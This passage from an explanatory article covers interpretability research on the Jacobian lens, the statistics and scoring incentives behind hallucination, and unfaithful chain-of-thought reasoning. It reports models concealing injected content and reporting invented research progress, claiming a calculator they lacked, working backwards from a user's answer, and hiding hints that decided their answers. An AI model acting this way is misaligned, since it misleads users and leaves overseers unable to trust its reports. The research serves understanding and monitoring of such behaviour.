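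The swaps often failed, however. On 50 two-step questions, they produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a broader test, the researchers made the same swap across different questions, such as replacing France with China in questions about France's capital, language and continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most of the failures came when the original concept was only weakly present.

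### What J-space is

The Jacobian lens provides one direction for each token in the vocabulary. J-space is the set of vectors made by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, each multiplied by a non-negative number.

J-space is not a linear subspace, though its name may suggest that it is. If you add any two vectors in a linear subspace, or reverse one, the result is still in the subspace, but doing the same in J-space can give a vector outside it.

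The earlier example with two neurons shows why. The directions were (1, 0) for "Texas", (−0.5, 0.87) for "Tuesday" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "piano". If we allow only one direction at a time, the equivalent of J-space is three rays that start from the centre of the sheet. Adding "Texas" and "Tuesday" gives (0.5, 0.87), which is not on any of the rays. The reverse of "Texas", (−1, 0), is not on any of them either. But if we allow any combination of the directions, they cover the whole sheet.

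A real model's vocabulary has more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so the tokens' directions may also span the entire space of activations. J-space would then not be a separate part of that space. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), each token's direction is a mixture of directions that the averaged Jacobian amplifies strongly and ones it amplifies weakly, so J-space is not just the few directions it amplifies most.

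In the middle layers, about 25 of the token directions are typically active at once, and they explain at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* points out that this figure doesn't mean J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions or contains a tenth of its information.

This small share has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split their vectors for these concepts into the part in J-space, which had only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. When they swapped one concept's J-space part for another's, the new concept moved into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

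### What happens when researchers suppress J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed J-space more generally. At each position, they removed the ten most active token directions across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output next.

Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But the heaviest suppression reduced its accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. It also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, probably because it could store intermediate results in the text.

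Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions" and lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve J-space. The results don't fully fit that description, because scores also fell sharply on TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, and the model could still pick the odd one out of a list.

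In a more targeted experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. Claude then said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

A model sometimes uses information that doesn't appear in the readout, so a concept's absence there is not good evidence that the model isn't using it. Claude could continue a passage of fixed-width lines and break them in about the right place, with no numbers in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". A swap changed this answer to "65", but a similar swap did not affect where Claude broke the lines.

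### Limits and criticisms

The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. A prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate a model with instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page) appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that the two belong together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the concepts are related.

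Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Barez and colleagues place the most informative range in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the earlier layers lack such concepts or the lens can't detect them. The averaging may be part of the problem. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the measured effect, and suggests discarding the rest as noise.

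Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda says he is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives a useful but approximate view of it. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

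Nanda's team also tried the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Several worked, including one on intermediate concepts in other languages. The tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, though Nanda says this could be because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker. The team noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in readouts for ambiguous sentences. English has no single token for that phrase, so the lens might miss the same concept in a model with a mostly English vocabulary.

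The most important difference was in the two-step questions, where swapping the final answer in Qwen worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This matters because a successful swap of the intermediate concept doesn't prove that a model takes two steps. Suppose the activations for "Paris" are roughly those for "France" plus a direction for "capital city". A model could then combine "French" and "capital" in one step, and replacing France with China would still change the answer to Beijing.

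Gurnee and colleagues tested this possibility in Claude and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, as we would expect if Claude works out the intermediate concept first. Nanda finds this persuasive, and suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy to require two steps.

Other details may also vary between models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined Ouro-2.6B, a small model that runs its layers repeatedly. In one version, how easily the lens could read which language a passage was in depended on whether the task required that information. In a version with further training on reasoning, the lens could read the language just as easily when it was irrelevant to the task.

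The "workspace" in the title of the J-space study comes from global workspace theory, which proposes that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see close similarities with J-space, but advise caution because a language model has no body and no lasting memory of events. The J-space experiments test which information a model can report and use. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and the explanations of their predictions don't depend on the answer.

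### What the text leaves out

The lens can help explain a model's puzzling answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and received fabricated results containing an allegation that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Claude didn't mention the allegation in its reply and reported invented research progress instead. While Claude was reading the results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Claude had identified the results as an attempt at manipulation. Nanda would not have thought of this explanation when first reading the conversation.

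The evidence here is weaker than in the spider experiment, because the researchers did not remove those words from the activations to see whether the reply would change. But the Dallas, rhyme and addition experiments did include such tests. They show that at least some predictions have intermediate steps that a person can follow, and that these steps may not be evident from the finished text.

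## Why models state falsehoods as readily as facts

The finished text also gives no sign of whether a statement is true. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each was in the requested format, so a reader who didn't know his birthday would have had no reason to doubt it.

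### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. False steps in a model's written reasoning can count. Gibberish doesn't count because it isn't plausible, and neither do stories the user asked for or guesses labeled as guesses, because the model doesn't present them as fact.

The word "unsupported" matters most when a model works from a document. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives two examples from earlier research. If a document gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021, the summary contains an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source. If the summary adds a claim about Chinese vaccine trials that isn't in the document, the hallucination is extrinsic, and the claim might be true.

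A false answer is a hallucination even if the model's most likely answer was right, because the definition applies to the output. For example, a model asked for the capital of Texas might give "Austin" a probability of 83 per cent, but the random draw could still pick "Dallas". A popular myth that the model repeats from web pages also counts, because it is false. Some researchers would exclude it because they define a hallucination as a statement with no basis in the prompt or the training data.

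Hallucinations are only one kind of error; a misspelt word, for example, doesn't state anything false. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. This hallucination may have a fairly mundane cause, since the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer.

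A liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to accept it. The definition of hallucination doesn't include belief or intent, so we can apply it without settling whether models have either. Hallucination can still be hard to distinguish from lying. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported invented research progress, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fraud". That output looked more like concealment than DeepSeek's guesses about a birthday did.

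The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by Hicks and colleagues that "hallucination" is the wrong word, because a model is indifferent to truth and doesn't misperceive anything. The argument fits pretraining well, since the penalty for a prediction depends on the training text and not on the world. It fits a finished chatbot less well, because some models have features that respond to whether a name is familiar, and these features affect whether the model answers at all.

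Other critics dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests an inner experience. Šekrst points out that human hallucinations involve perception, whereas a model's false statements don't correspond to any known mental state. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, prefers "confabulation", meaning that the model reconstructs a statement from patterns without detecting that it is wrong. According to Müller and colleagues, a search of fourteen databases found no consistent use of "hallucination". It is still the usual term, and replacing it wouldn't affect the evidence about causes.

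### Why true training data can lead to false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if all the training text is true. Their proof connects producing statements to judging whether statements are valid.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Then set a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it already gives each statement a probability. We say that the model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. The share of false statements that the model generates then has a lower limit:

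error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days with a 70 per cent forecast. Here, δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

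Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets the valid half of the test wrong and the other half right, for a test error rate of 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which matches the error rate of picking one of 365 dates at random.

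Real training text includes some birthdays and lacks others. Kalai and colleagues use the birthdays that appear only once to estimate how many are missing. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

Facts that appear only once in the training text help estimate how many facts are missing from it, even though a model could have memorised the ones that appear. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of past observations that occurred only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list, the next bird has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday mentions in the training text concern people whose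 birthdays appear only once, about 20 per cent of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, provided that the questions follow the same distribution as the training text.

The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the 20 per cent. One of them is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum is about 19 per cent with a billion examples but only about 8 per cent with a million.

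The theory helps to explain why models rarely misspell words or get national capitals wrong, since spelling follows patterns and capitals appear many times in the training text. False references are harder to explain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models are notorious for inventing references even though most publications appear repeatedly, in places such as reference lists and personal web pages. They suggest that a neural network may store such facts poorly even when it has seen them in training.

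### How tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks an answer, but most tests give no credit for that response. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, a guess earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points.

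| Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for a 60% guess | Guessing pays if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With no penalty, even a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

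Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its instructions suggested that an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

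OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how this can affect a ranking by comparing two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below follow from the first three.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
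| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. This comparison doesn't prove that benchmarks made o4-mini guess. OpenAI says evaluations influence which models and training methods developers choose, but don't directly cause hallucinations.

The *Nature* version tests that influence more directly. Kalai and colleagues had four models from different companies answer each SimpleQA question twice, compare the two answers, and decline to answer if they disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this simple remedy cut wrong answers from 28 to 9 per cent of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

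The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question and graded the answers by that rule. The remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. But stating the rule alone didn't eliminate overconfidence. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

### Hallucination rates in 2026

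Published hallucination rates can be very misleading unless we know what they are a percentage of. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, uses the measure in the last row of the SimpleQA table. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, lists rates of 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 for GPT-5.5, 48 for Claude Fable 5, 36 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

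When DeepSeek didn't answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 94 per cent of the time and said it didn't know about 6 per cent of the time. The rate excludes questions answered correctly, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still have a very high rate. GLM-5.2 scored within four points of GPT-5.5 on the company's general intelligence index, but its hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5.5's. This suggests that the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model to handle gaps in its knowledge.

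Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a much lower figure from November, 4.2 per cent, for a model that Google had not yet released. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. If the updated test uses the same measure as before, the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Those were at most 55 per cent of the total, so the model would have given wrong answers to at most 2.3 per cent of all the questions.

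False statements still cause trouble outside tests. By June 2026, a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. More lawyers may have used models and more people may have checked citations, so the increase doesn't show that models became less reliable.

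### Is hallucination inevitable?

Müller and colleagues summarise a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every input. Xu and colleagues represent the truth as a computable function that gives the right answer to each input, and define a hallucination as any inconsistency between the model and this function.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a system without hallucinations would be easy to build. It could look up facts such as the chemical symbol for gold in a database of questions and answers, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and respond "I don't know" to everything else.

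Both claims can be true because they rely on different definitions. If any response other than the right answer counts as a hallucination, so does "I don't know" whenever a right answer exists. If a hallucination has to be a false or unsupported statement, a model can avoid it by not answering. Under that second definition, Xu's result would mean that no model can answer everything correctly, which is much less surprising.

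Abstaining has drawbacks, though. The database would be useless for most of what people ask chatbots to do. The formula for the error rate also implies that a model that never errs on facts it can't learn must have a large δ, which means it matches its training text poorly. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

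A model that declines every question never hallucinates, so the practical difficulty is getting a model to decline only the questions it would answer wrongly. This doesn't always require a more capable model. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply decline questions in it, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate whether it has learned enough to answer.

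### What makes Claude answer or decline

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles unfamiliar names. When they gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

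In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sports promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. Features that are active in almost any chat had activated the "can't answer" group, so Claude seems to decline by default. "Unknown name" features added to the effect.

Claude can answer a question only when something overrides this default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude answered "Basketball".

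The researchers tested this explanation by changing the activations. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan was apparently not enough to make Claude decline. They also had to make their changes quite large, compared with the features' normal activations, before they saw interesting effects.

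### A paper Karpathy didn't write

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a hallucination that occurred without intervention. They asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

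None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan example were active for the question about Batson. When the researchers turned them on, Claude invented an answer, and the effect grew as they increased the activation. For the question about Karpathy, several of these features were already active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer.

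Claude therefore seems to have recognised Karpathy's name without knowing the answer, and this weakened its default refusal. It then guessed plausibly by pairing a deep learning researcher with a famous deep learning paper. The trace suggests that Claude's first mistake was answering at all, rather than confusing two memories of who wrote what.

### Evidence from other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller open models. They tested Gemma 2 2B on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active for known names of all four kinds, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for unknown ones, such as the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

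The researchers then asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined to answer almost all of them. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often, but strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. They also made Gemma refuse to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born, and invent a date of birth for a fictional player called Wilson Brown.

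These interventions were also very large, about twice the length of the model's whole activation vector. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence from larger models is less clear.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, although the refusals came from post-training. Post-training may therefore have repurposed a distinction the model learned in pretraining. The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces later layers' attention to the name, so less information about it reaches the position where the model predicts its answer.

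A partial replication by Kazei suggests that declining is not the default in every model. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, 784 factual questions. It answered 402 wrongly and declined 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. Qwen seems to answer by default and to decline mainly when the question contains a cue to do so, such as a recent year. Kazei also searched for a feature that marked false answers in general and didn't find one.

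Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. At a strength slightly below the length of the activation vector, 97 per cent of the new responses began like refusals, typically with "As", the start of a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. But only 30 per cent were refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer. Forcing the response to begin with those words, without changing any activations, worked about as well. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5 per cent of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei thinks post-training probably determines whether a model answers or declines by default.

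Models may also answer even when they detect that they should decline. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten models questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. They compared the highest score for a token that begins an answer with the highest score for one that begins an admission such as "unsure". This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every model, but on average the models still favoured answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

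The parts of the model that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining tended to act later and often too weakly to change the result. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network on the contributions of these parts, and it chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. Their results don't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so they don't directly explain the Karpathy citation.

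### Are hallucinations still mysterious?

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues wrote that hallucinations "need not be mysterious". Their statistical theory supports this for hallucinations in general. It explains why a base model will get some birthdays wrong and gives a minimum for how many, but it doesn't explain each particular error. An insurer can likewise predict roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing why any particular house will catch fire.

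This account doesn't explain why Claude credited Karpathy with that paper. The paper is famous, so its title and authors presumably appear many times in Claude's training data, and the argument about facts that appear only once doesn't apply. The lower limit on errors also depends on good calibration, which post-training can disturb. The incentive to guess may have played a part, but it applies just as much to the question about Batson, which Claude declined to answer.

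The trace at least partly explains the difference between the two answers. But it covers one answer from one model, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. It also doesn't explain why training produced "known answer" features that respond to a familiar name even when the relevant fact is missing.

Šekrst writes that we still lack clear insight into why specific hallucinations emerge. The Karpathy trace provides that insight for one case, but we still lack it for most. The remark that hallucinations need not be mysterious, which the *Nature* version omits from its abstract and main text, is therefore fair as a claim about why they exist but too strong as a claim about any particular one. A lawyer who wanted to know why a chatbot invented a particular court case would need a trace of that answer, and the tracing method doesn't give a satisfying one for most prompts.

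## When a model's account of its reasoning is invented

A lawyer who finds an invented court case in a chatbot's answer could ask the chatbot where the case came from. The reply would probably be fluent and sensible, but it could be invented too. A chain of thought could also be invented, yet readers easily mistake it for a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers often treat it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, most of them from mid-2024 to mid-2025. They estimate that 21.7 per cent relied on the written reasoning as a description of what the model had computed. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

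### False steps and unfaithful accounts

Hallucinated reasoning can have two faults. A step can be false or unsupported, such as "7 × 6 = 32". The account can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe how the model produced the answer, even if every step is true. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1. The arithmetic was correct, but the model had combined a rough estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit.

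Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a different process, in which training adjusts its weights to improve its answers. This would explain why Claude explained the sum as a textbook would, although it had never learned to add that way.

An account is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, whether or not the output is true. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, which has a perimeter of 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the incorrect sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning that sum, its account is unfaithful because it leaves out the deciding factor. A step is also suspect if replacing it with its opposite wouldn't change the model's answer. A faithful account can be a summary rather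 than a list of every multiplication in the network, provided that it includes all the important causes and relates them correctly.

An answer can be true or false whether its account is faithful or not, so there are four combinations.

| | Faithful account | Unfaithful account |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | √0.64 = 0.8, worked out from the square root of 64 | 36 + 59 = 95, explained by carrying the 1 |
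| False answer | 17 × 6 = 92, because the model took 7 × 6 to be 32 | cos(23423), guessed wrongly and attributed to a calculator |

The multiplication is a made-up example of a mistake reported faithfully. If a model really adds 60 and 32 to get 92, and writes that it did, the account contains a false step but shows where the mistake is. Claude's account of 36 + 59 contains no arithmetic mistake, but it wouldn't help anyone predict when Claude will make a mistake in addition. The cosine is a real case, and a lucky guess would have made the answer correct without making the account more faithful.

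A model's stated reasoning can include a false step that the model didn't use to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 cm, then uses the correct figure of 13 cm a few lines later and gets the right perimeter.

### How false steps arise

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial networks, which can be pictured as people linked by relationships. The models had to write a path from one person to another. Because the researchers had built the networks, they knew which links were real.

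In one experiment, each prompt listed some of the links in a ten-person network, and the model was supposed to use only those. Early in training, it often used links that existed in the full network but not in the prompt. For example, the prompt might link John to Kim and Kim to Scott, and the model would go straight from John to Scott. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse. The model learned the full network before it learned to stick to the prompt, and with very few training examples, it never fully learned to do so. The prompt doesn't support such a step, though the step might be true in another context.

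In a second experiment, the prompt named only the start and end of the path, so the model had to rely on memory. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent in many networks, then fell as training continued. In one set of networks it dropped from 97 to 85 per cent. The models had begun to skip people. If the real path went from David to John to Kim, a model might falsely write that David was linked directly to Kim. Dai and colleagues call this path compression.

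The researchers think this happens because Kim often appears shortly after David in the training paths, so the model gives "Kim" a high probability even though the two have no direct link. The models tended to skip people with few links and jump to people with many. Adding layers didn't prevent this, and it also happened when the researchers turned the paths into short stories about colleagues and friends.

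Both mechanisms could produce a chain of thought that reads smoothly but contains a false step. It's less clear how much of the false reasoning in commercial chatbots they explain. The models were small, and in the second experiment they trained on the same data many times, probably far more often than a commercial model sees most of its training text. The experiments also tested only whether the steps were true, not whether they were faithful.

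### A cosine worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues traced three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku to test whether its written reasoning was faithful to its internal computation. In one, which involved the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the trace confirmed this. When the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, Claude sometimes expressed doubt but still reached the correct result.

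The other two calculations involved cos(23423), which Claude can't work out directly. In one case it said it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The trace showed no sign of a real calculation, so the researchers concluded that Claude was probably guessing and called this bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed, such as one based on the fact that cosines of random numbers are most often close to 1 or −1.

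In the third calculation, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and got 4. The trace showed that Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer, although it appeared to have checked that answer. Features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and Claude gave that as the cosine.

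The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5. Each change moved Claude's response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new number. To reach 3, for example, Claude would need a cosine of 0.6.

A reader would have had trouble noticing this. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so even someone who did a rough check might have accepted 0.8. The last step was also partly faithful, since Claude did use 0.8 × 5 to reach 4. The unfaithful part was the suggestion that 0.8 came from the cosine.

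The trace doesn't show why Claude paid attention to the user's answer, because the method takes attention as given. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find when they chose the problem, which made the analysis much easier than checking an ordinary conversation.

### Testing with hints

Tracing takes too much work to be a practical way to measure how often models give unfaithful accounts. An easier test is to ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

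Barez and colleagues describe an early experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who ordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position (B, for instance). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. When explaining their choices, the models never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

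Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They gave the models six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged it only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

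Because hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) did not use them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A, and collected ten responses to each question. One question in each pair should get a "yes" and the other a "no".

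Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered that the Ajay River in India was not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the researchers reversed the question, it often answered that the salt flat was not south of the river either. Its stated reason this time was that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent. The model seems to have been biased towards answering "no" and produced an argument to fit.

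The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was far more accurate on one question than the other, and its mistakes matched a leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These figures are much lower than the failure rates in the hint tests, partly because they are shares of all pairs, not just of those where something is known to have influenced the answer.

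Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's reasoning could be inconsistent but still faithful, if reversing a question changes which facts the model recalls. They think this is unlikely to fully explain the results, because they could partly detect the leaning in the activations before the model had written any reasoning. *Would this change your answer?*, a study from August 2026, also found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, and chains of thought that left out important parts of the decision.

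### Results from 2026

More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged it 39.7 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale 89.9 per cent. The models acknowledged 53.9 per cent of the hints that gave the user's opinion, but only 35.5 per cent of those that appeared to be the model's own earlier answer.

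A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information in their answers, though the gap may also exist simply because the answers are shorter. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including the commercial models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could answer correctly at least half the time, then planted a wrong answer in the metadata as a hint. They measured how often the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage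 points for GPT-5.5 but only 3 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model also from OpenAI.

They also tested OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. After supervised finetuning, the model often followed hints but was fairly open about doing so, and it sometimes worked out the right answer before describing how it switched to the wrong one. After a form of preference tuning, it followed fewer hints but more often built an argument for the hinted answer and presented it as its own. The test covered only one family of models, but it suggests that training can make reasoning less faithful while improving the answers.

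### What hint tests can measure

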